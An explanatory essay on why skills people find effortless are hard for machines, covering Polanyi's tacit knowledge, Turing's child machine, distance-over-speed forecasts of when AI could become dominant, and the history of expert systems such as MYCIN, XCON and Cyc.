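# Skills people find effortless and machines find hard, and what the gap says about when AI could become dominant

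## The gap, two ways to close it, and how it becomes a forecast

People recognise objects, cross crowded rooms, follow conversations and judge situations without knowing how they do it. Researchers in artificial intelligence have tried since the 1950s to give machines the same skills. For most of that time, machines did badly at them while doing arithmetic faster than any person, a contrast now called Moravec's paradox. The capability gap is the difference between what people can do and what the best machines at a given time can do, measured task by task. Many writers have taken its size as a sign of how far off dominant AI is, meaning AI that outdoes people across most of the work on which economic and political power depends. They set the threshold for dominance at different levels, and the differences matter. Whether a wide gap implies a long wait depends on how the gap closes, which depends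 on what sort of knowledge people have and machines lack.

Telling a cup from a chair is an effortless skill, one that nearly everyone uses without deliberate thought, but it is hard for a programmer to write down as rules. Defining a cup as a small open container with a handle leaves out many tea cups and lets in measuring jugs. *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* (Autor, 2014) starts with a list of a chair's features: legs, arms, a seat and a back. A program that requires every feature misses chairs without a back or legs, but if the back is optional, some tables qualify. Autor, an economist at MIT, adds that a chair is defined by its purpose, which is for a person to sit on it. A traffic cone looks a little like a chair, and ruling it out takes some reasoning about the human body. The rule for chairs therefore needs further rules about anatomy and comfort, which the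 programmer also lacks.

The categories in people's heads have blurry boundaries, not precise definitions that people simply can't put into words. In *Natural categories* (1978), a psychology experiment, thirty college students judged whether each of 540 items belonged to a named category, then repeated the task in a second session. They agreed that a chair is furniture and that a cucumber is not, but they disagreed with one another about bookends and often changed their own answers between sessions. So a rule with a sharp boundary would misdescribe the skill, even if someone managed to write one.

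Tacit knowledge is knowledge that a person uses but cannot state as rules. The term comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher. His book *The tacit dimension* (1966) grew out of lectures at Yale in 1962. Its best-known phrase, "we can know more than we can tell", was already in his 1964 lecture at Duke University, *The Structure of Tacit-Knowing*. His usual example was that most people can pick out an acquaintance's face among a million others but cannot say how they do it.

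A person who claims to know things he cannot tell invites suspicion, so Polanyi (1966), in *The Logic of Tacit Inference*, used an experiment in which a second person could observe such knowledge. In 1949 the psychologists Lazarus and McCleary briefly showed people nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. The subjects soon showed signs of expecting a shock when one of those syllables appeared, but when questioned they could not identify the syllables. Polanyi reports that another psychologist, Eriksen, disputed the result for years and accepted it in 1960.

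Polanyi also proposed a reason why people can't put what they know into words. When someone waves a hand in front of their eyes, its colour, shape and size appear to keep changing, yet they see one unchanging hand. Perception combines the image with many clues from the edge of the visual field, the eye muscles and the inner ear. Looking at a finger through a pinhole in a sheet of paper cuts off the clues from the edge, and the finger then seems to swell as it comes closer. Polanyi called a person's attention to the hand *focal* awareness and their reliance on the clues *subsidiary* awareness. Nobody can sense some of the clues at all, and others stop working once a person attends to them, as when a pianist concentrates on his fingers and paralyses his own movements.

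Even a correct rule may be useless to the person who has it. A cyclist who tips by an angle α must steer towards the fall, on a curve whose radius is proportional to v²/α, where v is the speed. Nobody learns to ride from that formula, as Polanyi pointed out, but a program can calculate v²/α many times a second and turn the handlebars to match. Encoding means writing knowledge into a machine by hand, as rules, facts or program code. It can succeed with a skill that is tacit for the person who has it, provided that somebody else has found the law behind the skill. Physics supplied that law for bicycles, but no comparable law existed for chairs.

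Polanyi himself went further, arguing that cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, wrongly took mental processes to consist of explicit performances that a computer could reproduce. But part of his argument was about whether a machine could think or feel, which he would have denied even if it copied the outward actions perfectly. That part leaves open whether a machine could do the work. In the Duke lecture, he conceded that a machine might conceivably compute the position and shape of every object in a scene from a pair of stereoscopic photographs, though he could hardly think of a purpose for the result. Robots with two cameras now use such measurements to steer.

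Preston (2022) argues on philosophical grounds that Polanyi was wrong to find a single pattern in all the problems he applied his theory to. If Preston is right, recognizing faces, riding bicycles and forming scientific hunches may be hard to describe for different reasons, and a machine's success or failure at one of them is weak evidence about the others.

People learn some of their effortless skills. Adults see objects with almost no effort, but in Polanyi's account they learned to as infants and kept improving with practice. Medical students struggle for weeks before they can see the true shapes in an X-ray of a lung. People who wear glasses that swap left and right stumble around for days, even though they know exactly how to correct for the swap. Eventually they see properly again, without knowing how. Stratton, who discovered the effect in 1896, could find his way around after eight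 days. Practice worked in these cases where instruction had not, and it might work for machines too.

### Turing's sum and the child machine

Alan Turing compared the two methods well before Polanyi's book. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), he proposed the imitation game, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He then asked how anyone could write a program that played the game well.

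Turing began with size. Estimates of the brain's storage ran from ten billion to a million billion binary digits. He inclined to the lower values and suspected that most of the space went on visual impressions. For satisfactory play he would have been surprised if a machine needed more than a billion digits, "at any rate against a blind man". By his figures that is half the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. His own output was about a thousand digits of program a day, so he supposed a team of sixty:

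60 workers × 1,000 digits × 365 days × 50 years ≈ 1.1 billion digits

He wrote that the team might finish in fifty years "if nothing went into the waste-paper basket". It would also have to work weekends to finish in that time, because at 250 working days a year it would need about 67 years.

Knowing what to write is a harder problem than the amount of labour. Sixty people working for fifty years is 3,000 years of work, which a staff of 3,000 could in theory finish in one. But the estimate depends on each worker knowing every day which thousand digits to write, and for effortless skills nobody knows. Later builders of expert systems, programs that hold a specialist's knowledge as rules, had trouble even with people who could talk about their work.

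Turing agreed that nobody could write a set of rules covering what a person should do in every conceivable circumstance. His example was traffic lights. Drivers stop at red and go at green, but a fault might light both at once. Perhaps it is safest to stop, but stopping may well lead to some further difficulty that the rule-writer did not foresee. A narrow domain is a task area with a fixed set of situations and a clear test of success, such as chess, and a list of rules for it can be complete. An open-ended domain, such as running a company, keeps producing new kinds of situation, and success in it is hard to define. Traffic is much less narrow than the highway code suggests.

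Turing argued that the shortage of rules does not show that human beings cannot be machines, as some people had inferred. He distinguished rules of conduct, which a person can be conscious of and act on, from laws of behaviour, which are laws of nature as they apply to a human body, such as "if you pinch him he will squeak". People who lack complete rules of conduct may still be governed by complete laws of behaviour. Such laws can be found only by scientific observation, and no amount of searching would justify saying that there are none. A skill that nobody can put into rules may therefore still be mechanical, and a machine could have it if there were some way to give it the skill without dictating rules.

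"Some more expeditious method seems desirable", Turing remarked after his sum, and he found it by asking how an adult mind comes to be as it is. He listed three components:

- the initial state of the mind, say at birth;
- the education it has had;
- other experience, of a kind that nobody would describe as education.

A programmer could write a program for a child's mind, rather than an adult's, and then educate it. Turing hoped that a child's brain is like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". If so, little would have to be programmed. He assumed, as a first approximation, that educating the program would take about as much work as educating a human child.

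Turing did not expect a good child machine at the first attempt. The experimenter would teach one, see how well it learned, then try another. Turing likened this to evolution, with the machine's structure as the hereditary material, changes to it as mutations, and the experimenter's judgement as natural selection. He thought it would be faster than evolution, because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change that would fix it.

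Teaching can also be slow. If the teacher can only reward and punish, Turing observed, the pupil cannot take in more information than the number of rewards and punishments. Delivering a billion binary digits at one signal a second, day and night, would take almost 32 years, which is not much of an improvement on the sixty programmers. So he wanted other channels, such as a symbolic language in which the teacher could give orders. He pointed to Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, as evidence that education is possible as long as teacher and pupil can somehow communicate in both directions. He had also built a small child machine and taught it a few things, but he admitted that his teaching method was too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a real success.

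Turing left open how much such a machine should contain before its first lesson. It could be as simple as possible, or it could have a complete system of logical inference built in. With built-in logic, the machine would start its homework once it held as established facts that the teacher had told it to and that whatever the teacher says is true. The learning starting point is everything a system has before it learns a task: its structure, its objective, its built-in knowledge and any earlier training. This is broader than Turing's initial state because it includes what the system has kept from previous training. The starting point also matters for any comparison with people, because a machine that starts blank and one that has already had years of training are in different positions when they first encounter a chair, even if they get the same lessons.

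With this method the programmer no longer needs to know the rule, and may not know it afterwards either, since Turing expected a teacher to be "very largely ignorant" of what goes on inside the pupil. Autor described the same trade-off 64 years later. Conventional programming tells a computer precisely how to do a task, while a machine-learning program infers statistically from many labelled examples which attributes make an object more or less likely to be a chair. Autor noted the irony that the programmers cannot get an explanation out of the result, so the knowledge is now in the machine but still tacit.

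### From a distance to a date

Turing's sum has a form that later forecasts share. A distance of a billion digits, at 60,000 digits a day, comes to roughly fifty years:

time left = remaining distance ÷ speed

Here, "time left" means the number of years until AI reaches a stated level. The equation relates it to the size of the gap, which is a separate quantity. Turing made little use of his own answer and instead proposed a different method of work, with a different speed.

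Forecasters who apply the formula to AI as a whole have no digits to count, so they ask researchers how far their field has come. In *AI Progress Estimate*, the economist Robin Hanson guessed in 2012 that twenty years of the work he knew best had covered 5 to 10% of the distance to human-level ability. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* divides the years spent by the fraction covered to estimate the total time needed, then subtracts the years spent to get the time left. The answers depend heavily on who replies. The median was 36 years in one survey and 372 in another.

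Dividing the distance by the speed gives the right answer if forecasters can measure the distance, if the speed stays roughly constant, and if AI has to cover the whole distance before it is dominant.

Measurement is the least secure of these. Human ability has no unit comparable to digits, so nobody can say what share of the way to running a company a machine has covered once it recognises chairs. *The AI Progress Paradox* argues that each time machines manage something like image recognition or the bar exam, people discover how much more there is to human-level ability. If that is right, people tend to underestimate the remaining distance. They could also overestimate it, because tasks that look separate may draw on one underlying skill, and a machine that acquired that skill would be able to do several of them at once.

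AI Impacts explicitly assumes that progress will continue at the average rate people have observed so far. It warns that this method may overstate the wait if progress is accelerating, as 67% of respondents to its 2016 survey thought it was in their own subfields. Turing's child machine would have broken the trend in a different way, by making most of the sixty programmers' work unnecessary without making them any faster. Nobody could have predicted that from a record of their past output.

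Whether AI must close the whole gap depends on where the bar is set. *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* uses the share of economic tasks that AI could readily automate, whether or not anyone has done so yet. It marks points at 20% and 100%, and suggests that the second might not be much harder to reach than the first. AI Impacts sets the bar at the point when the median subfield reaches human level, which leaves up to half of the subfields short of it. If the bar is the last task on a list, AI will have passed most of the other milestones earlier, as Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, pointed out in a 2016 review of forecasts. Katja Grace (2015), who has published much of AI Impacts' work, conceded that people who call the term "human-level AI" misleading have a point. Some authors set the bar higher still, at superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human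 ability. *Superintelligence Reading Group 2* cites surveys in which AI researchers gave a 10% chance that superintelligence would follow human-level AI within two years and a 75% chance that it would within thirty. Two authors writing about AI overtaking people may therefore have dates in mind that are decades apart.

Engineers can also get around part of the gap by simplifying the surroundings until the machine can work in them, which Autor called environmental control. In 2014 no robot could affordably replace the people who picked assorted goods off warehouse shelves. Kiva Systems, which Amazon had bought two years earlier, instead made robots that carried whole racks of shelves across a level floor to a person who did the picking. This left the gap in dexterity as wide as before, but the warehouse needed much less dexterity. Whether such changes bring dominance closer depends on how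 much power comes from the part of the work that people keep.

An invented example gives an idea of how many years each assumption can add to or take off the forecast. Suppose AI has covered 10% of the distance in the past twenty years. At that speed, half a percentage point a year, the remaining 90% will take 180 years. Now suppose the speed stays the same for five more years, then doubles, and doubles again every five years after that.

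| Years from now | Speed (points a year) | Distance left at the end (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.5 | 87.5 |
| 5–10 | 1 | 82.5 |
| 10–15 | 2 | 72.5 |
| 15–20 | 4 | 52.5 |
| 20–25 | 8 | 12.5 |
| 25–26 | 16 | 0 |

AI closes the gap in about 26 years. In year ten, 82.5 points remain. An observer who divided that by the speed of the previous five years would forecast about 82 more years, but the gap actually closes in about 16. In year twenty, more than half the gap remains, with less than six years left.

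The other two assumptions could be wrong in the same example. The forecasters may have overestimated AI's progress, and it had covered only 5% of the distance. Or AI may become dominant at the halfway mark.

| Version of the example | Years left at constant speed | Years left if speed doubles every five years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% covered, whole distance needed | 180 | 26 |
| 5% covered, whole distance needed | 380 | 31 |
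| 10% covered, half the distance needed | 80 | 20 |

If speed is constant, misjudging the distance adds two centuries to the forecast and moving the bar removes one, but if speed keeps doubling, either change shifts the date by only five or six years. The exact width of the gap is therefore worth arguing about mainly among people who already agree that speed is constant.

The example does not show that AI's speed doubles, and no doubling continues for ever. It also favours a slower forecast in one respect, because it starts the acceleration today. If speed had already been doubling every five years for the past twenty, the average of half a point would understate the present speed, and the remaining 90% would take about 16 years. If speed instead halves every twenty years from now on, AI will only ever cover another 20 points.

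## 1965 to 1995: writing expert knowledge down as rules

Specialists can usually explain their decisions better than most people can explain how they recognise a chair. A physician choosing an antibiotic can point to a laboratory result, the patient's age or a recent operation. In the mid-1960s the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg, both at Stanford, started DENDRAL, a program that applied this kind of knowledge to chemistry. It proposed structures for an unknown compound from the fragments that a mass spectrometer had recorded. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* describes DENDRAL as the first AI program to emphasise specialised knowledge over general problem-solving methods.

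These programs became known as expert systems, and they have two main parts. The knowledge base holds what the specialist knows, mostly as rules of the form "if A and B, then C". The inference engine applies those rules to a particular case. It contains no chemistry or medicine, so someone can add or correct a rule without rewriting the rest of the program. A knowledge engineer fills the knowledge base by interviewing the specialist, turning the answers into rules, testing the rules on real cases and taking the mistakes back to the specialist.

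People wrote knowledge down as if-then rules long before computers. By about 650 BC, Babylonian scribes had catalogued thousands of tablets of if-then omens, and some of the omens gave a prognosis based on a patient's symptoms.

### How MYCIN reached a recommendation

MYCIN, which a Stanford group began building in the early 1970s, advised physicians on treating bacterial infections. Edward Shortliffe, then a medical student, got the medical knowledge from two physicians, Stanley Cohen and Stanton Axline. The group first considered storing it as a network of linked facts, but the physicians' knowledge of infections was too loosely structured for that, and they found rules easier to follow and criticise. Shortliffe always had a working prototype, so at each meeting Cohen and Axline could see the effects of the rules they had stated.

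Rule 36, which van Melle prints in *The Structure of the MYCIN System*, concerns an organism that a laboratory has grown from a patient's sample. Under this rule, if the organism is gram-negative (the result of a standard staining test), rod-shaped and anaerobic (it grows without oxygen), there is suggestive evidence, at a strength of 0.6, that it is a bacteroides. The 0.6 is a *certainty factor*, a number that runs from −1 for a statement that is certainly false to 1 for one that is certainly true.

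Rule 60, from Shortliffe's *Details of the Consultation System*, takes over where Rule 36 ends. If the organism is a bacteroides, it recommends choosing among five drugs, with clindamycin and chloramphenicol weighted highest. MYCIN mostly worked backwards through its rules, from what it had to find out to the facts it needed. Slightly simplified, the two rules connect like this:

1. The goal is a treatment. Rule 60 could supply one, but only if the identity of the organism is known.
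2. Identity becomes the new goal, and the inference engine retrieves every rule that draws a conclusion about it, including Rule 36.
3. Rule 36 needs the stain, the shape and the response to oxygen. Where no rule can supply one of these, the program asks the physician.
4. If the answers fit, Rule 36 concludes that the organism is probably a bacteroides, and Rule 60 then lists the drugs.

The program carries uncertainty from one step to the next by multiplying the certainty of a rule's least certain condition by the rule's own certainty factor. If the physician is sure of the stain and the shape but only 0.8 sure that the organism is anaerobic, Rule 36 gives its conclusion a certainty of 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48.

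Two rules can also support the same conclusion. The University of Hong Kong's *MYCIN* gives Rule 50, which infers a bacteroides at 0.7 from different evidence: the patient has a primary infection of the blood, the culture came from a normally sterile part of the body, and the organism probably entered through the gut. When two positive certainty factors a and b support one conclusion, MYCIN combines them as

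a + b(1 − a)

With Rule 36 at 0.6 and Rule 50 at 0.7, that makes

0.6 + 0.7 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.88

Rule 36 leaves a doubt of 0.4, and Rule 50 removes seven tenths of it, which brings the total certainty to 0.88. The order of the rules makes no difference. A third rule with a certainty of 0.4 would raise the total to about 0.93.

The same formula gives the chance that at least one of two independent events happens, so it overstates the support for a conclusion when two rules rest on overlapping evidence. The total also rises quickly, with ten weak rules at 0.2 each combining to give 0.89. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, a chapter from inside the project, notes this rise and describes a worse fault in the original scheme, which subtracted the evidence against a conclusion from the evidence for it. Eight or nine supporting rules might bring a conclusion to 0.999, and then one contrary rule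 at 0.8 would cut it to 0.199, just under MYCIN's 0.2 cutoff for disregarding a conclusion. Around 1977 van Melle changed the formula, and the same conclusion then stayed at about 0.99.

Cohen and Axline used phrases such as "suggests" and "lends credence to", and somebody had to turn these into decimals. A few of the numbers came from published statistics, such as the causes of meningitis at different ages. Most combined how likely a diagnosis was with how harmful it would be to miss it. The rule that points to the bacterium *Pseudomonas* in burned patients leaves out other likely organisms, because *Pseudomonas* is often fatal and resists most common antibiotics. The physicians could state their rules, but the numbers were partly guesses about their own judgement. The team knew of better-founded schemes but kept this one, mainly because MYCIN's advice was good.

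### Ten cases of meningitis

The evidence for that came from a blinded trial reported in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, by Yu, Fagan and colleagues. A physician who did not know MYCIN's methods chose ten difficult cases of infectious meningitis from a county hospital's records. Five members of Stanford's infectious-disease faculty, a research fellow in the same field, a resident and a medical student each read a summary of every case and prescribed drugs for it. They could use textbooks and take as long as they liked. MYCIN worked from the same summaries. The treatment the patients had actually received made a tenth set of prescriptions.

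Eight specialists from other institutions, who had all published on treating meningitis, then judged the 100 prescriptions without knowing who had written them or that one prescriber was a program. They marked each prescription as equivalent to their own choice, an acceptable alternative, or unacceptable. The table counts the first two marks as acceptable.

| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable", out of 80 | Share | Cases in which treatment missed a treatable organism |
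|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 | 65% | 0 |
| Best-rated faculty member | 50 | 62.5% | 1 |
| Research fellow | 48 | 60% | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 | 57.5% | 0 |
| Resident | 36 | 45% | 1 |
| Lowest-rated faculty member | 34 | 42.5% | 0 |
| Medical student | 24 | 30% | 3 |

The faculty averaged 55.5%. MYCIN led the best of them by two ratings out of eighty, on ten cases, so the trial is better evidence that it prescribed about as well as specialists than that it beat them. The judges also disagreed considerably, since even the top prescriber failed to satisfy them a third of the time. Yu and colleagues attributed the result partly to thoroughness, because a physician has to think of a rare disease to recognise it, while a program goes through every relevant rule each time.

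People had already used their effortless skills before the trial began. In one case, an important clue was purpura, purple spots on the skin. MYCIN had a rule for purpura, but a person had to see the spots and write them down. According to the researchers, MYCIN would have treated the right disease even without that clue. All ten prescribers worked from paper, so the comparison doesn't show who would do better at a bedside. MYCIN never went into routine practice, where a physician would have had to type answers to about fifty questions.

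### XCON and the price of keeping up

Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), then a major computer maker, built its VAX machines to order, typically from about 90 components. Customers picked from a large catalogue, and some orders contained parts that would not work together or left out something essential. Staff called technical editors checked the orders by hand, which held up production. DEC had failed three times to automate the job with conventional programs. In 1978 it turned to John McDermott at Carnegie Mellon University. His group wrote an expert system called R1, which DEC later renamed XCON.

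The prototype that DEC tested in 1980 had about 750 rules and a database of some 4,000 parts. According to *Expert Systems* (Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik, 1986), DEC almost cancelled the program three times because the word "expert" had raised high hopes and it kept making mistakes. More than 50 person-years of further work brought it to about 3,500 rules, a net gain of roughly one rule per person per week.

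Much of this effort went into tasks the prototype was already supposed to handle. According to Bobrow and colleagues, just under 40% of 2,500 added rules made major refinements to the program's knowledge, and another 10% made minor ones. About 35% dealt with new types of computer, and some 15% extended the job to matters such as laying out cables. The refinements, at around 1,250 rules, outnumbered the 750 rules they refined.

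DEC had a good way of finding what to refine in XCON. An order that XCON got wrong would sooner or later show up as a machine that nobody could assemble. A group logged each reported problem and traced it to a component's description, a wrong rule, a missing rule or a mistake in the typed order, and DEC made a particular person responsible for each kind of fault.

By 1986 the system was configuring over 97% of VAX-11 orders. Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)* reports that it had processed 80,000 orders by then, with 95 to 98% accuracy. Time's *Putting Knowledge to Work* put the savings at $25 million a year. The technical editors stayed on and took on the more interesting problems.

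The rules soon went out of date because DEC kept releasing new products. Soloway (1987), in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME*, counted 6,200 rules and estimated that about half of them changed every year, or about twelve each working day. Polit, who worked on AI at DEC, wrote in *R1 And Beyond* that maintenance is probably the largest cost of an expert system. DEC's first maintenance team needed about a year and a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon to learn to maintain a thousand rules. The company later trained maintainers with a fourteen-week course and a nine-month apprenticeship.

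Bobrow and colleagues called the upkeep expensive but well worth it, though they didn't say how much it cost. A rough calculation supports their judgment, since savings of $25 million spread over 3,100 changed rules come to about $8,000 per change, enough to pay for several weeks of an engineer's time in the 1980s. The bigger problem was that each change was getting harder to make, because a new rule could interfere with old ones. By 1987 DEC was rewriting the system in a new language designed to make the rules easier to maintain.

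### The bottleneck and the edge of the domain

In *Knowledge Engineering: The Applied Side of Artificial Intelligence* (1980), Feigenbaum described knowledge acquisition as the critical bottleneck in AI. He thought an expert system's performance came far more from its knowledge than from clever inference, so progress depended on how fast people could supply that knowledge. At the time, one computer scientist sat with one expert and drew out rules of thumb. The term *knowledge acquisition bottleneck* refers to how slow and expensive it was to get knowledge out of experts and into a rule-based program, a problem that faster computers did not ease.

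Tacit knowledge accounts for part of the bottleneck, as the trouble with certainty factors shows, but other causes are more mundane. With MYCIN, an expert stated medical knowledge in English and a programmer translated it into code. Van Melle reports that the rule format was sometimes too simple for complex medical decisions. Experts new to the system also had trouble with its backward reasoning, though they soon adapted, and some felt that writing rules had made their own decisions more consistent. At Xerox, the builders of Pride, a program that helped engineers design the paper path in copying machines, found that no single person had all the knowledge they wanted. One engineer knew about rollers and another about vacuum transport. Some could produce a plausible design but could not analyse whether it would work.

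The MYCIN group tried to speed up rule-writing by having experts correct the program directly. When the program got a case wrong, the expert would propose a new rule, and software would check that the rule at least applied to that case. This made it quicker to enter a rule that somebody had already thought of, but it helped less with rules that no one thinks of until something goes wrong.

Those missing rules cause *brittleness*, the tendency of a program that performs well inside its domain to fail badly just outside it. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, gave an example in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (1984). When a user tells MYCIN that a patient has cholera bacteria in the intestines, it recommends two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but by then the patient would probably have died from loss of fluid. A physician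 would replace the fluid first. MYCIN was built to choose antibiotics, and its choice of antibiotic was reasonable.

The failure comes without warning because the program prints bad advice in the same form as good advice. Bobrow and colleagues traced this to the way people write the rules, which are specialised for one task but usually do not specify where they stop being valid. MYCIN used short chains of rules to connect symptoms with diseases and diseases with drugs, but had no model of how a disease causes symptoms or how a treatment cures it. A human specialist whose expertise runs out can fall back on physiology, and then on what everyone knows about bodies, time and death.

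Researchers did build programs that reasoned from principles, such as Sophie, which could work out how an electronic device should behave and which part might have broken. In 1986 such programs were still too slow for large practical jobs. Principles of electronics or physiology also would not have been enough, because programs needed everyday knowledge too. Douglas Lenat, another AI researcher, liked to cite a car-loan program that approved an application from a teenager who claimed to have held the same job for twenty years, a problem people can spot without expertise in lending.

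### Cyc

Lenat's answer was to write down what everyone knows. He started the Cyc project in 1984 at the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation, a research consortium in Austin, Texas. In *CYC* (1986), Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd argued that common sense knowledge could overcome both brittleness and the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. They judged that decades of work on two attractive ways past the bottleneck, programs that learned for themselves and programs that understood English, had failed to scale up because the programs lacked a large base of knowledge about the real world. A program learns a new fact most easily when it already has nearly all the related knowledge. So people would have to enter the first large body of common sense by hand, after which the program could read and learn the rest. Meanwhile, expert systems could use the shared base whenever their own rules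 did not cover a case.

The project's staff used an encyclopedia to find what was missing. They looked at articles and asked what a reader must already know to understand them. Encyclopedias leave out this knowledge, such as that people die once, that a parent is older than a child, and that water runs downhill.

In 1983, Lenat met at Stanford with the computer scientist Alan Kay and several leading AI researchers, and they estimated that the work would take 1,000 to 3,000 person-years. By 1986, Lenat's published estimate was 250,000 rules and 350 person-years.

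Cyc's staff wrote their assertions in a formal language called CycL. A simple one looks like this:

`(genls Dog Mammal)`

It means that every dog is a mammal. A rule uses variables, which begin with a question mark:

`(implies (and (isa ?X ?SUB) (genls ?SUB ?SUPER)) (isa ?X ?SUPER))`

If X belongs to a group, and that group is part of a larger one, then X belongs to the larger group. Given that Fido is a dog and that dogs are mammals, the inference engine can use this rule to conclude that Fido is a mammal. Researchers hoped that enough of these trivial steps would add up to something like judgement.

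Adding more facts also produced contradictions, such as "there are no vampires" and "Dracula is a vampire." The staff first tried to keep the entire knowledge base consistent, then gave up and divided it into *microtheories*, contexts that only had to be internally consistent. This solved the logical problem, but somebody now had to specify which context applied when.

Lenat's 1995 article *CYC*, in the *Communications of the ACM*, reported that the project had taken about a person-century of work and held roughly a million hand-written assertions on some 100,000 concepts. He illustrated their use with a search through captioned photographs. A user asks for someone smiling, and the program finds a picture captioned as a man helping his daughter take her first step. The request and the caption have no words in common, but the program links them through assertions that parents love their children,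 that a first step is a milestone, that people are happy when someone they love reaches a milestone, and that happy people smile.

The staff had written a million assertions, four times the number planned in 1986, in less than a third of the planned time. Under that plan, this should have been more than enough. But the program was still not learning the rest of human knowledge by reading, which had been the reason for writing the first part by hand. An assertion may be smaller than what Lenat had meant by a rule. Even so, his estimate failed because the amount of common sense needed was much larger than he had thought, or because the unit he was counting did not measure it, and not because the staff wrote too slowly. Turing's count of digits had the same weakness.

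The work continued at Cycorp, which Lenat led from the mid-1990s. By 2017 the knowledge base had about 24.5 million assertions and had taken well over 1,000 person-years. Its useful results came mostly from bounded tasks. At the Cleveland Clinic, Cyc helped medical researchers turn questions in English into searches of patient records. *Project Halo: Towards a Digital Aristotle* (Friedland et al., 2004) describes a project in which Cycorp and two other teams encoded 70 pages of a chemistry textbook, at a cost of around $10,000 a page. All three systems then answered new examination questions about as well as the median human candidate.

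Push Singh and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology gathered common sense from volunteers instead of paid staff, inviting anyone with a web browser to contribute to Open Mind Common Sense. *Open Mind Common Sense* (2002) describes how the first version of the site collected about 450,000 statements at almost no cost per fact. Contributors wrote in ordinary English, so they didn't have to learn CycL, but the meaning of their statements was less exact. The word "bat", for example, could mean an animal or a piece of sports equipment, and that ambiguity has to be resolved for an inference engine. The second version therefore asked people to fill in templates, clarify which sense of a word they intended and check one another's entries.

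This partly solved the labour problem, but it also showed that much of the bottleneck is in what volunteers can supply, which is limited to what they think to mention and can put into a sentence.

### Lenat's defence, and an obituary

Lenat defended the approach until he died in 2023. That year he and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, which lists sixteen things a trustworthy AI needs and argues that the language models of the time fell short on them. They wrote that these models produced text that was plausible but not necessarily correct, could not be relied on for long chains of deduction, and could not show where each step of an answer had come from. Cyc can print its whole argument and the origin of every assertion in it. MYCIN had a modest version of this feature in the 1970s. A physician who typed "why" got back the rule that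 the program was trying to apply.

Lenat and Marcus admit that inference is far too slow in a logic rich enough to express whatever people can say in English. Cyc gets around this with more than a thousand special-purpose reasoning modules. They proposed combining Cyc with a language model, which would supply breadth while Cyc checked the reasoning. The argument is strongest on auditing. It is weaker as a defence of Cyc's route to general common sense, because the paper includes no systematic test of Cyc and a language model on the same everyday questions, and the requirements it lists are close to the ones Cyc was designed to meet.

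Yuxi Liu's *Obituary for Cyc* (2025), an essay based on archival research, is much harsher. Liu puts the total at about 30 million assertions, 2,000 person-years and $200 million, and concludes that the project failed. Cyc never became able to learn mostly by itself, and Cycorp was so secretive that outsiders have little evidence of general intelligence to examine. That secrecy also makes Liu's verdict harder to confirm or refute. But Liu seems right that forty years is a long time for a system with general common sense to go without a convincing public demonstration.

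### Why the same method paid at DEC and stalled in Austin

XCON needed more upkeep than Cyc, so upkeep does not explain the difference between them. Half of XCON's rules changed every year, while most of what Cyc's staff wrote down about parents, water and death will stay true indefinitely.

DEC could tell what XCON was missing. Every order tested the rules, a failed order showed which rule was at fault, and each repair was worth money immediately. The catalogue was long but finite, and DEC had designed everything in it, so for most questions somebody there knew the answer. XCON also did not have to cover every case, because technical editors could handle the orders it got wrong. MYCIN similarly relied on physicians, who supplied it with observations and would have noticed a patient dying of cholera.

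Cyc's staff had no such list of failures to work through. Nobody can list every situation in which common sense might matter, so a million assertions could leave any given question unanswered, and the staff would choose the next million largely by what they happened to think of. Common sense is also most useful in situations nobody foresaw, where no expert is available to supply the missing rule. Lenat had seen that a program would eventually have to acquire this knowledge for itself, and he expected hand-written knowledge to make that learning possible. The systems that later replaced rule-based ones learned from examples instead.

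## The 1980s: the claim that easy things are hard for machines

Programs that could choose antibiotics did not know that water runs downhill, so Cyc's staff had to type it in. Robot builders had found the same imbalance more than a decade earlier. By 1965 computers could prove theorems, solve calculus problems and play good checkers. In the early 1970s, groups at MIT and Stanford connected television cameras and mechanical arms to their computers so that the programs could gather their own information. The roboticist Hans Moravec recalled in *The Universal Robot* (1991) that the outcome was a shock. The reasoning programs did about as well as college freshmen, but the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks on a table, and often failed completely.

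In *Mind Children*, Moravec (1988) gave the contrast its best-known wording. He wrote that computers can fairly easily match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but that giving them a one-year-old's perception and mobility is "difficult or impossible". Three years later, Carnegie Mellon University, where he worked, had two desk-sized computers that played chess at the level of the world's top hundred players. Somebody had to type in the moves, because a machine that could find and move ordinary chess pieces was still complicated and unreliable.

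### Minsky, Brooks and Knuth

Marvin Minsky (1982), in *Why People Think Computers Can't*, had already called this "a somewhat unexpected paradox". Minsky, who co-founded MIT's AI laboratory, pointed to the order in which programs had appeared:

- In 1956, a program by Newell, Shaw and Simon proved theorems in mathematical logic.
- In 1961, James Slagle's program solved calculus problems and got an A on an MIT exam.
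- Around 1965, Daniel Bobrow's program solved high-school algebra problems stated in words.
- Around 1970, Terry Winograd's program could stack children's building blocks, rearrange them and put them in boxes.

Minsky explained the order by how much knowledge each task needs, and of what kinds. Slagle's program held about 100 facts, and Winograd's needed about 1,000. Expert knowledge can be brief and simple even if it was very hard to discover. Galileo saw the need for calculus but could not invent it, and any student can now learn it. Playing with blocks requires knowledge of shapes, colours, space, time and words all at once, and the parts of the program have to check one another. When one part tentatively labelled "pick" as a verb, another checked whether a block is something a person can pick up.

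Two programs are a small sample, and Minsky added that expert thinking is only sometimes simpler than everyday thinking. Configuring computers was also a job for experts, and the program XCON eventually needed 6,200 rules to do it.

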